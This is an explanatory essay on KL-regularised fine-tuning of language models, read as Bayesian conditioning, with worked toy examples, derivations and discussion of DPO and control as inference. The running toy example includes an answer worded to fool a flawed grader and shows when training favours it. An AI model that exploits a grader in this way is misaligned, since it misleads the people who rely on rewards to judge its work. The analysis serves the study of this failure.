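# KL-Regularised Fine-Tuning of Language Models and Bayesian Conditioning

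## Language models as probability distributions, and fine-tuning with a KL penalty

KL-regularised fine-tuning adjusts a language model to increase its reward, a number that scores each output, while keeping the model close to its starting point. It keeps the model close by penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Natasha Jaques and colleagues used such a penalty in 2017 under the name "conservative fine-tuning". In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues combined it with rewards that a model had learned from human judgements, which became a common method for training chatbots.

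The best model the method could produce is the original model with each output's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Bayes' rule, which revises beliefs in the light of evidence, also multiplies old probabilities by a factor and rescales them. Based on this resemblance, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argued in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this kind of fine-tuning is an update on evidence, with the original model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

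### From next tokens to whole outputs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Suppose someone asks a language model to name a European capital, and it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2 as the first token. After "Paris", it gives a probability of 0.7 to the marker that ends the output. The complete output "Paris" then has probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the other 0.06 belongs to longer outputs that begin with the same word. The probabilities of all possible outputs, calculated this way, add up to one, so a model that predicts one token at a time also defines a distribution over complete outputs.

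Most outputs have tiny probabilities. Even if each token in a 100-token answer had a probability of 0.9, the model would produce that answer about three times in 100,000 draws. People therefore usually work with logarithms, which turn the product of token probabilities into a sum.

A user supplies a prompt, and the model adds a completion, or output. The model's probability distribution over outputs depends on the prompt. Below, the prompt stays fixed, and π(x) is the probability that model π gives to output x. Lambert's *Course Prereqs*, the refresher for a course on the later stages of language-model training, distinguishes this distribution from the procedure that draws from it. For example, a developer can always take the most likely token instead of sampling, and get quite different text from the same model. The mathematics here concerns only the distribution.

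### Rewards from people and from automatic checks

Ordinary training shows a model the correct next token at every step. A reward provides much less information, because it is a single number for a finished output and does not indicate which tokens were responsible for it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several outputs, each receives a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more probable. The process then repeats with new outputs from the updated model.

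In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and its score serves as the reward. In the usual set-up, the predicted probability that people prefer an output scoring r₁ to one scoring r₂ is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). If one output scores one point higher than the other, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding five points to every score would not change them.

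Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. In *Lecture 5*, Lambert contrasts a request to explain opportunity cost, where graders must judge clarity and completeness, with a request for the sum of all primes below 20, where a program can award one point if the final answer is 77. A program can also check code by running tests. Lambert adds that the clean split is mostly a teaching device, since current training mixes both kinds of reward.

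Whether the reward used in training comes from a reward model or an automatic check, it is only a proxy for what the designers want. A reward model reflects disagreements among the annotators whose judgements it was trained on. Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known RLHF projects in which annotators agreed on 68% and 72% of comparisons. An automatic check avoids this problem but measures only what its programmers specified.

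### Four answers to one prompt

As a toy example, suppose the prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, and the model has only four possible answers. A flawed reward model scores each answer.

| Answer | Description | Probability before fine-tuning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct, by adding the primes in order | 0.30 | 1 |
| B | Correct, by an unusual grouping of the primes | 0.02 | 1 |
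| C | Wrong, because it counts 1 as a prime | 0.679 | 0 |
| D | Wrong, in wording that fools the grader | 0.001 | 2 |

The third column gives each answer's probability under the base model, written π0. "Base model" here means the model just before reward fine-tuning, which has often already been trained on instructions. Other writers call it the reference model or the prior. The base model answers correctly 32% of the time. Its expected reward, the average reward of its answers weighted by their probabilities, is 0.30 + 0.02 + 0 + 0.002 = 0.322.

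### What reward alone does

If training maximises only expected reward, the optimal model gives D every time. Expected reward is the average of the four scores weighted by their probabilities, so any probability on A, B or C keeps it below D's score of 2, the highest of the four. Training therefore raises expected reward from 0.322 to 2 and reduces accuracy from 32% to zero.

The argument works for any number of outputs. If a single output has the highest reward, the optimum puts all probability on it. If several tie for the highest reward, the optimum puts all probability on that group, and every way of dividing it within the group gives the same objective value. The calculation does not use the base model's probabilities.

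Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, ran the experiment on GPT-2, a small language model by today's standards. In one test, the reward was 1 if a text contained the word "Paris" and 0 if it did not. The base model used the word in about 5 of every 10,000 texts. After training on the reward alone, the model produced a stray word or two and then repeated "Paris" over and over.

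The theorem does not require the model to repeat "Paris". Many sensible sentences mention Paris once and earn the full reward, and a second "Paris" adds nothing to it. A model that spread its probability over ordinary sentences about the city would have been just as optimal, but the objective did not favour it. A likely explanation for the repetition is that "Paris" was the one token all the rewarded texts shared, so every update made it more probable at every position.

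Another of their runs illustrates the theorem more clearly. The reward for a text was its probability under GPT-2 if it contained the required word, and zero otherwise. One text usually scores highest under this reward, so ties for the top score are rare. When the word was "Vampire", all 10,000 sampled outputs were the same line of rules text from a card game.

Whether collapse is a fault may depend on the task. Korbak and colleagues hold that even with a perfect reward, nobody would want a language model to produce only its single best text. That is hard to dispute for open-ended writing but much less obvious for summing some primes, and Khalifa and colleagues concede that one good output can be enough in a task like translation. One could also argue that anyone who values variety should write it into the reward. For tasks with a single best answer, Korbak and colleagues reply that the spread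 of a model's answers carries information about its uncertainty, and that some methods improve accuracy by sampling many answers and comparing them. A more practical worry, illustrated by the toy case, is that when the reward is a flawed proxy, the model may collapse onto the output that the grader most overrates.

### KL divergence, in both directions

Preventing collapse takes some measure of how far the new model has moved. For two distributions p and q, the KL divergence is

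KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) )

where the sum runs over all outputs. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Take a base model that answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, and a fine-tuned model that gives each answer half the time. Then:

KL(fine-tuned‖base) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats

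KL(base‖fine-tuned) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

The order of the two distributions in a KL divergence matters because the first supplies the weights. Suppose the base model outputs "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, while the fine-tuned model always outputs "yes". Then KL(fine-tuned‖base) is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats, but KL(base‖fine-tuned) is infinite because the base model sometimes outputs "no" and the fine-tuned model never does.

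When a model is trained to approach a target distribution, KL(model‖target) is called the reverse KL and KL(target‖model) the forward KL. The fine-tuning penalty, KL(π‖π0), is a reverse KL with the base model π0 as its target. The penalty is small if the fine-tuned model π merely stops producing an output that was rare under π0. It is large if π gives high probability to an output that was very improbable under π0, and infinite if π gives any probability to an output that had zero probability under π0.

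The KL divergence is a sum over every possible text, which is infeasible to compute, so training estimates it by sampling outputs from the current model and averaging ln(π(x)/π0(x)) over them. A small batch can give a negative estimate, even though the true divergence is never below zero.

### The KL-regularised objective

Putting reward and penalty together gives the objective:

J(π) = (expected reward under π) − β · KL(π‖π0)

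β sets the penalty for moving away from the base model, in units of reward per nat. In effect, each sampled output receives its reward minus β · ln(π(x)/π0(x)). If fine-tuning makes an output ten times as likely as it was under the base model, that output's reward is reduced by about 2.3β each time it is sampled.

The toy case shows how much depends on the price. Always giving A lies ln(1/0.30), or 1.20 nats, from the base model. Always giving D lies ln(1/0.001), or 6.91 nats, away. Here is the value of the objective for three candidate models:

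| Model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, unchanged | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Always A | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Always D | −4.91 | −1.45 | 1.31 |

At β = 1, the KL penalty for either change outweighs the gain in reward. At β = 0.5, always giving the common correct answer scores better than leaving the model unchanged, and at β = 0.1, always giving the answer that fools the grader scores highest. None of the three models is optimal at any of these settings, since the optimum keeps some probability on all four answers. But the optimum follows the same pattern, staying close to the starting model when β is large and being dominated by the reward as β shrinks towards zero.

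Khalifa and colleagues also ran the Paris experiment with Ziegler's method, which includes the penalty, and set a target divergence of 6 nats. The model then produced readable sentences instead of endless repetition, though one called Paris "a major tourist attraction in the Middle East". The penalty preserves the base model's tendencies, and GPT-2 was fluent but unreliable. The penalty also didn't always keep the outputs varied. With a reward for very positive text, the same method produced one sentence 4,418 times in 10,000 samples.

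Developers have changed how they set β over the years. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, Ziegler's team chose a target divergence and used a controller that raised β when the model's divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. Developers later settled on a small constant, such as the 0.05 in one open-source training library. Lambert writes in *Regularization* that some kind of KL penalty remains the most popular safeguard in RLHF as of 2026.

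In RLVR, many recipes for single-turn mathematics set β to zero, on the grounds that a checked answer is harder to exploit than a learned score. Recipes for agents, which work through many steps with tools, differ. Those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models from 2026, dropped the penalty, while Lambert cites the coding model Composer 2 as a case where it was brought back for stability. In a project on agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they left it out. Without the penalty, the objective is again reward maximisation, and the optimum no longer depends on the base model, which serves only as the starting point for training.

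### Bayes' rule

Someone in a windowless office thinks there is a 20% chance that it is raining. A colleague walks in with a wet umbrella. Wet umbrellas turn up 90% of the time when it rains and 5% of the time when it doesn't (somebody has washed one, perhaps). Bayes' rule says to multiply each prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, which is called the likelihood:

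Rain: 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18

No rain: 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04

The two products add up to 0.22, so dividing each by 0.22 makes them sum to 1. The chance of rain is now 0.18/0.22, or about 82%, which is called the posterior. In symbols, P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e), where h is the hypothesis and e is the evidence.

In the Bayesian reading of fine-tuning, the possible outputs are the hypotheses, as "rain" and "no rain" were earlier, and the base model supplies their prior probabilities. The likelihood is less clear, because a reward of 2 is not a probability, unlike the chance of seeing a wet umbrella on a rainy day. This raises the question of whether the optimum of the KL-regularised objective is a posterior or only looks like one. Trained models also may not reach that optimum, since the algorithm adjusts a finite network from a limited number of samples. If they do come close, it remains to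 ask what a developer can control under the formula, such as whether anyone can make the correct answers in the toy case more likely without also promoting D.

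## The optimal fine-tuned model as a Bayesian posterior

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derive the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective in an appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization*, using a few lines of algebra. Bayes' rule gives the same optimum once we specify what serves as the evidence.

### Deriving the optimum

Write the expected reward and the penalty as sums over all outputs:

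J(π) = Σ π(x) · r(x) − β · Σ π(x) · ln( π(x) / π0(x) )

The reward r(x) equals β · ln(exp(r(x)/β)), because the logarithm undoes the exponential. Substituting this brings everything under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(x) · ln( π(x) / [π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β)] )

This is almost −β times a KL divergence. The trouble is that the terms in square brackets don't add up to one, so they are not a probability distribution. Call their sum Z:

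Z = Σ π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Dividing each term by Z gives a proper distribution, the tilted distribution:

π*(x) = π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The square bracket is therefore Z · π*(x), and Z can leave the logarithm as a term of its own:

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

Z depends on the base model, the reward and β, but not on π, so training cannot change the first term. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical. The objective's maximum is therefore β · ln Z, and only π* reaches it.

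The result also covers networks that cannot represent π* exactly. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) prove in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that the best model within any restricted family is the one with the smallest reverse KL to π*. This divergence differs from the penalty, which measures how far the model is from its starting point.

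A second proof shows more intuitively why the optimum has this form. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) uses calculus to find the point where no small shift of probability between outputs improves the objective. At that point the penalised reward, r(x) − β · ln(π(x)/π0(x)), is the same for every output. If one output had a higher penalised reward than another, moving a little probability towards it would improve the objective. Its penalty grows with its probability, so the advantage eventually disappears. Solving for π(x) gives the formula for π* again.

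The formula requires β to be positive and Z to be finite, and Z is always finite if the rewards have an upper limit. Any output that has zero probability under the base model also has zero probability under π*. Z is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible text and has to be computed separately for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it takes a lot of computation, so developers cannot simply calculate π* and sample from it.

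### The four answers at three settings of β

With only four possible answers, Z is easy. At β = 0.5, the factor exp(r/β) is about 7.39 for a reward of 1, exactly 1 for a reward of 0, and about 54.6 for a reward of 2:

A: 0.30 × 7.39 ≈ 2.217

B: 0.02 × 7.39 ≈ 0.148

C: 0.679 × 1 = 0.679

D: 0.001 × 54.6 ≈ 0.055

The total, Z, is about 3.10, and dividing by it gives the column for β = 0.5:

| Answer | Reward | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
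|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, common) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.524 | 0.716 | 0.013 |
| B (correct, unusual) | 1 | 0.02 | 0.035 | 0.048 | 0.001 |
| C (wrong) | 0 | 0.679 | 0.436 | 0.219 | about 0 |
| D (fools the grader) | 2 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.986 |

The optimal model answers correctly 56% of the time at β = 1 and 76% at β = 0.5, but only about 1.4% at β = 0.1. Accuracy peaks at roughly 86% near β = 0.31, where C and D each have about 7% probability. As β decreases further, D gains more probability than C loses, so accuracy falls.

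A remains 15 times as likely as B in every column. The general rule is

π*(x) / π*(y) = ( π0(x) / π0(y) ) · exp( (r(x) − r(y)) / β )

and since A and B have the same reward, the exponential is 1. Whatever made the base model prefer the ordinary way of adding up primes survives fine-tuning intact. Adding the same number to every reward also leaves π* unchanged, because only differences between rewards enter the rule.

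The identity for J also holds in this example. At β = 0.5, the tilted distribution π* scores β · ln Z ≈ 0.57, while a policy that always gives A scores 0.40. The difference of 0.17 is β times the reverse KL between the "always A" policy and π*, which is 0.33 nats.

### Treating success as evidence

For the formula to be an actual case of Bayes' rule, the factor exp(r(x)/β) has to be the probability of some evidence. A line of research called control as inference supplies the evidence by inventing a variable. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes a yes-or-no variable O, where O = 1 means "this choice is optimal". For whole outputs, with β included, its definition is

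P(O = 1 | x) = exp(r(x)/β)

Levine admits that this may look like a "peculiar and arbitrary choice", and defends it by the posterior that follows from it.

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the definition works only if no reward is positive. Subtracting the highest reward from every reward ensures this and does not change π*. In the toy case, the rewards for A, B, C and D become −1, −1, −2 and 0. At β = 0.5, A and B then each have a 13.5% chance of counting as optimal, C has a 1.8% chance, and D has a 100% chance.

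Now suppose the base model draws an answer, a suitably biased coin decides whether it counts as optimal, and someone who has not seen the answer learns that the coin came up "yes". How likely is it that the answer was A? The overall probability of a "yes" is

P(O = 1) = 0.30 × 0.135 + 0.02 × 0.135 + 0.679 × 0.018 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.057

and Bayes' rule gives P(A | O = 1) = 0.30 × 0.135 / 0.057, or about 0.716 before rounding the inputs. That is A's probability in the table, and the other three answers match as well. The tilted distribution is the posterior over the base model's outputs, given that the output was optimal in this sense.

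"Optimal" here means only "highly scored", so D counts as optimal with certainty even though it is wrong. The designers stipulate that O equals 1 without anyone observing it, and whether a stipulation can serve as evidence is open to dispute. Fan calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood" and π* a "Gibbs posterior", which are the usual names when a score replaces a real probability of evidence.

In some cases the likelihood has an everyday meaning. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(r) is that probability, and π* is the distribution of the base model's texts given that they are inoffensive.

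Levine's framework comes from control problems such as robotics, where an action's outcome can depend on chance. Conditioning on success makes an action look good even if it usually ends badly and only sometimes yields a very high reward, because it selects the lucky cases. The resulting behaviour is risk-seeking. A model that writes text on its own avoids this problem, because its next state is always the old text plus the chosen token.

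The difficulty returns when the model queries a search engine or talks to a person. Reweighting whole transcripts by their reward would also make helpful replies from the search engine or person more likely, which training the model cannot do. Levine solves this by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and optimising only the model's choices. The best achievable model is then no longer a simple reweighting of whole transcripts by their reward.

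### The evidence lower bound

Statisticians often face posteriors they can write down but not compute. Variational inference approximates such a posterior by searching a manageable family of distributions for the member closest to it. For a language model, the family contains every distribution the network can represent under some setting of its parameters.

The search needs something to maximise that does not require Z. Take the logarithm of the probability of the evidence, using rewards shifted so that none is positive, and multiply and divide by π(x) inside the sum:

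ln P(O = 1) = ln Σ π(x) · [ π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / π(x) ]

The right-hand side is the logarithm of an average taken over outputs of π. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

ln P(O = 1) ≥ Σ π(x) · ln[ π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / π(x) ] = (expected reward under π)/β − KL(π‖π0)

The last expression is J(π)/β. Statisticians call it the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, because it can never exceed the log-probability of the evidence, ln P(O = 1). The difference between the two is exactly KL(π‖π*). In the toy case at β = 0.5, ln P(O = 1) is −2.87 and the bound for a model that always gives A is −3.20, so the gap is 0.33 nats, as before.

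Maximising the KL-regularised objective is therefore variational inference. Training raises a lower bound, and each increase in that bound brings the model closer to the posterior in reverse KL.

### Where the idea came from

Levine traces the connection between control and inference to Rudolf Kalman, who showed in 1960 that an algorithm for estimating the state of a system could also solve certain control problems. Emanuel Todorov, Bert Kappen, Marc Toussaint and others developed more general versions in the 2000s and early 2010s. Brian Ziebart used a related model to infer from people's behaviour what rewards they were pursuing.

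Ziebart's version in effect treated all actions as equally plausible beforehand. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) instead used a trained model as the prior, a network that had learned to predict the next note of a melody. They called it the "prior policy" and rewarded a copy of it for following rules of music theory. Their objective was the expected reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence from the prior. This is the evidence lower bound with c in place of β.

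Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, introduced this objective to RLHF. In one experiment, they used a classifier trained on Amazon reviews as the reward in place of human judgments. Because they knew this reward exactly, they could estimate the highest reward achievable at each KL divergence and plot their trained models against it. According to Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, the 2019 paper mentions the optimal policy only briefly and doesn't derive it.

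### What Korbak, Perez and Buckley concluded

Ziegler and colleagues gave practical reasons for the penalty. It keeps outputs varied, stops the model from moving to texts on which the reward model is unreliable, and, in their style tasks, keeps the writing coherent and on topic. Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty has a deeper justification. The online version of their argument, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, says that "KL penalties aren't a hack". Approximating the posterior by variational inference leads to an objective that already contains the KL term.

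The algebra supports this for anyone who already wants the posterior, but it gives no reason to want it. One reader of the online version replied that staying close to the original distribution did feel like a hack, useful mainly for keeping the model exploring and for letting the reward model keep up. Another disagreed, arguing that people may never be able to give reliable feedback on something as hard as whether a model is telling the truth, and that staying close to existing data protects against bad feedback. Both arguments are about how far to trust the reward and the base model, which the derivation does not settle.

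A more useful consequence, and probably the most durable part of the paper, is the separation of two jobs. The developer first chooses a target distribution, which Korbak and colleagues call modelling, and then finds a way to produce outputs from it, which they call inference. The target need not involve an exponentiated reward at all. To stop a model from cursing, one can use

π*(x) = π0(x) · b(x) / Z

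where b(x) is 1 if the text contains no curse word and 0 if it contains one. (The published paper has these two values swapped.) Texts with curses then have probability zero, and all others keep their relative probabilities. Khalifa and colleagues had used targets of this kind, with a yes-or-no feature that every output must satisfy.

Separating the choice of target from how well training approximates it helps to diagnose failures. In the toy case at β = 0.1, the target gives D, a wrong answer, 98.6% of the probability, so a better training algorithm would produce more wrong answers. In one run, Ziegler's method gave the same very positive sentence in almost half of its samples, which looks like a failure of approximation. The reward there was a yes-or-no feature, so π* would have kept the base model's relative probabilities among very positive texts, and no single sentence would have come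 close to that share.

Different methods can also target the same posterior. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) sample from it approximately without changing the model's parameters, which suits commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain.

Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for fine-tuning language models. They observe that reinforcement learning without a KL term makes models degenerate, while methods that minimise a divergence without being reinforcement learning work well. Their example is the method of Khalifa and colleagues, which minimises the forward KL to its target and gets results comparable to KL-regularised training. They infer that fine-tuning succeeds by bringing the model close to a target distribution rather than by maximising reward.

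Target distributions can also express goals that rewards on single outputs cannot. For example, the requirement that half of the biographies be about women applies to the whole distribution, so no score for an individual biography can capture it. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, therefore treats RLHF as a special case of matching a target distribution.

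The first of the two observations has not held up, since developers now train mathematics models with β at zero and these models do not collapse into gibberish. A reader of the online version anticipated this in 2022, pointing out that a well-tuned algorithm can drop the penalty if it limits how much the model changes at each step. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms also work unchanged on the penalised objective. The penalised reward is unusual because it depends on the model's own probabilities, but Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues show that the extra term this adds to the gradient averages to zero.

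Commenters on the online version of the paper disagreed mainly about what a language model is for. If the model is a decision-maker acting in the world, its developers may want one best action per situation, and the original distribution matters only as a means. If it is a store of knowledge and common sense, staying close to human text may have value in itself. This is a reasonable account of the disagreement, but it makes the case for the Bayesian view depend on the model's purpose, whereas the paper presented that view as simply the better theory.

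Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. It also doesn't explain why, in one large RLHF project, the expected reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. The formula for π* partly explains this relationship. If the base model's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the tilted distribution has an expected reward σ²/β higher than the base model's and a KL divergence from it of σ²/(2β²) nats. The gain in reward is therefore σ times the square root of twice the KL divergence. However, this relates the optima for different values of β, and a model partway through training need not be any of them.

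### Reading a reward off a model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, runs the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x) = β · ln( π*(x) / π0(x) ) + β · ln Z

so anyone who knows the base model and the optimal model can recover the reward, apart from the unknown Z. In the usual model of human preferences, only the difference between two outputs' rewards matters, and for two answers to the same prompt β · ln Z cancels. In the toy case at β = 0.5, A's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.716 and C's falls from 0.679 to 0.219. The formula then gives a reward difference of 0.5 × (0.87 + 1.13) = 1, as it should. DPO puts the model in training in the place of π* and adjusts it until these implied differences predict which answers people preferred. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. On models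 of up to six billion parameters, it matched or beat a standard RLHF algorithm at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue.

If a fine-tuned model π gives positive probability to the same outputs as the base model π0, it is the exact optimum for the reward r(x) = β · ln(π(x)/π0(x)). Every such model is therefore the posterior for some reward, however its developers trained it.

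## Whether the update deserves the name Bayesian

Almost any fine-tuned model is the posterior for some reward, so calling it a posterior is not very informative by itself. The name is informative only if the parts of Bayes' rule correspond to things that can be identified separately: the hypotheses, the evidence, and the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. The update should also behave as a Bayesian update does when evidence arrives in pieces, or when the same evidence arrives twice.

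### What the probabilities are about

In the umbrella example, either it was raining or it wasn't, whatever anyone believed. In fine-tuning, the hypotheses are outputs. When π* gives answer A a probability of 0.716, the model will produce that text 71.6% of the time. This is not a 71.6% confidence that A is correct. A and B both give 77 as the sum of the primes, so they cannot be rival hypotheses about it.

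The fine-tuned distribution is a Bayesian posterior only for someone who knows that a hidden draw from the base model was labelled "optimal" by a coin toss whose bias depends on the draw's reward. Fine-tuning goes further than updating that person's beliefs about the draw, because it makes the model generate its later answers with the same probabilities.

Prompting a model with worked examples fits the usual pattern better. In Fan's account, the hypotheses are the tasks the user might have in mind, and the likelihood is the probability that a given task would produce those examples. An ideal predictor updates its probabilities for the tasks and then averages their predictions. Fan calls this simply a Bayes posterior and reserves the term "generalized" for updates on rewards.

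In machine learning, "Bayesian" often refers to probabilities over a network's weights. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) constructs such a posterior for reinforcement learning. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data under every setting of the weights, but because the policy being trained also collects the data, the natural definition gives that probability only for the setting that collected them. The paper therefore borrows a likelihood from control as inference, and the result is again a Gibbs posterior. This posterior represents uncertainty about which network is best, whereas KL-regularised fine-tuning produces one network and no measure of uncertainty about its weights.

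Reweighting a model's outputs can also reweight their hidden causes. Suppose half the texts that a base model imitates come from careful writers, who get a sum right 90% of the time, and half from careless ones, who get it right 30% of the time. Among the correct answers, the careful writers' share is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. Bayes' rule gives the same probability that an unknown writer is careful, given that they got the sum right. This assumes that the base model's distribution has this structure.

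### When the exponentiated reward is a likelihood

RLHF uses real evidence, the comparisons people make between outputs. Korbak's doctoral thesis describes alignment as conditioning a base model on evidence about human preferences. Strictly, though, the comparisons are evidence about what people like, and a Bayesian would use them to assign probabilities to possible reward functions. The usual method keeps only the best-fitting reward function, which the formula for π* treats as given. The "evidence" in that formula is the stipulation that the output was optimal.

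Whether exp(r/β) is a likelihood depends on where the reward came from. It is a likelihood if r/β is the logarithm of the probability of some event given the output. In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues recommend asking people how probable it is that an output has some yes-or-no property, and using the logarithm of their estimate as the reward. If the estimates for two outputs are 0.9 and 0.3, then at β = 1 the update triples the first output's probability relative to the second's, as Bayes' rule requires.

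Where that isn't possible, they suggest at least bounding the reward, which limits how far the update can go. The limit can be very loose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.05, the ratio of one output's probability to another's can grow by a factor of up to e²⁰, or about 485 million.

Rewards learned from comparisons come close to supplying a likelihood. In the usual model of preferences, exp(r₁ − r₂) is the odds that people prefer the first output to the second. A likelihood has to be the probability of the same event under each hypothesis. Here the event can be that people prefer the output to a fixed, much better rival, because the probability of that is nearly proportional to exp(r). Suppose the rival has reward 5. In the toy case, D (reward 2) would beat it 4.7% of the time, A (reward 1) 1.8%, and C (reward 0) 0.67%. Each extra point of reward multiplies the chance of winning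 by 2.6 or 2.7, which is close to e. At β = 1, π* is therefore roughly the distribution of the base model's outputs given that they beat a much better rival, and the approximation improves as the rival's reward increases.

A reward of 1 for passing an automatic check and 0 for failing is harder to interpret as Bayesian evidence. The exponentiated reward then corresponds to a checker that passes every correct answer and a fraction e^(−1/β) of the wrong ones. That fraction is 13.5% at β = 0.5 and about one in 22,000 at β = 0.1, but developers do not choose β to match the real checker's error rate.

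*Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (2026) identifies when the optimum is literally a conditional probability under one joint distribution of outputs and evidence. For each prompt, r(x)/β must equal ln( P(x | e) / P(x) ) up to a constant. A single reward that is bounded above can always meet this condition, because the biased coin supplies a suitable joint distribution. The condition becomes restrictive when several updates must share one joint distribution, because their rewards must then be consistent with one another.

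### Order and repetition

Even when exp(r/β) is not a real likelihood, the update keeps much of the formal behaviour of Bayes' rule. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to the optimum for one reward, r₁, then takes the result as the new base model and fine-tunes it for a second reward, r₂. The two factors multiply:

π0(x) · exp(r₁(x)/β) · exp(r₂(x)/β) = π0(x) · exp( (r₁(x) + r₂(x))/β )

One round of training with the summed reward gives the same model as two separate rounds, in either order. In the toy case at β = 0.5, D had a probability of 1.8% after the first round. If a reviewer then spots the trick, and a second round gives D a reward of −2 and everything else 0, D's probability drops to 0.03%, exactly what it would have been if the reward model had scored it 0 from the start.

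This property also explains why the formula uses an exponential. Suppose a reward of r multiplied an output's probability by g(r), for some increasing function g. For two rewards applied in succession to have the same effect as their sum, g(r₁ + r₂) must equal g(r₁) · g(r₂), and the only increasing functions that satisfy this are exponentials.

In practice, developers can easily lose this property. The second round must measure its KL penalty from the model that the first round produced. If it uses the original base model instead, the optimum depends only on that model and r₂, and r₁ has no effect. The second reward must also be independent of the first round. Training a new reward model on the updated model's outputs breaks this condition, because a different first round would have led to a different second reward.

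Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the posterior unchanged, just as in Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally probable under every hypothesis does not change how probable each hypothesis is. But the denominator of Bayes' rule also measures how surprising the evidence was, as with the 22% chance of a wet umbrella. Z does not measure surprise for an arbitrary reward, because the added constant changes Z but not the posterior.

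The weight β in effect sets how many times each observation is counted. Since exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, training with β = 0.02 has the same optimum as counting each observation 50 times at β = 1. A reader of the essay by Hubinger and colleagues suggested that the weak penalties used in practice might be like updating on a pretend dataset with "50 of each RL example". Statisticians call a posterior "tempered" when its likelihood has been raised to a power.

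In the office example, one wet umbrella multiplied the odds of rain by 18. Counting it 50 times would put the odds at about 10⁶² to one. That would be reasonable if 50 colleagues had each come in separately from outside with a wet umbrella, but only one did.

Whether β = 0.02 overcounts depends on the units of the reward, because doubling both r and β leaves π* unchanged. A reward learned from comparisons has a natural unit, since its differences are log odds, and β = 1 applies those odds unchanged. Suppose 70% of people prefer one output to another. The preferred output's probability relative to the other rises by a factor of 2.3 at β = 1 and by a factor of 2.5 × 10¹⁸ at β = 0.02. Using β = 0.02 also multiplies any error in the estimated reward difference by 50.

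A developer may still have a good reason to choose the smaller β. If 70% of users prefer an answer, it can make sense to give that answer every time instead of most of the time. But this is a decision about how to act, and it doesn't strengthen the evidence about people's preferences.

Developers can also overcount evidence without changing β. If they periodically reset the reference to the current model and continue training with the same reward, each completed round counts the same evidence again. Two rounds have the same optimum as one round with half the β.

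### Requirements on averages

Some requirements apply to a whole distribution, such as that half of the biographies be about women. Khalifa and colleagues then target the distribution that meets the requirement with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. If 10% of the base model's biographies are about women, the target multiplies the probability of each of these by 5 and that of every other biography by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Relative probabilities within each group stay the same.

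Philosophers call this Jeffrey's rule, after Richard Jeffrey, who proposed it for evidence that leaves a person uncertain. Someone who glimpses a cloth by candlelight, for example, may become 70% sure that it is green. The rule sets the probability of "green" to 0.7 and leaves all probabilities conditional on the colour unchanged. Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which the new probability is 1. Conditioning the base model on "the subject is a woman" would make all the biographies about women rather than half of them.

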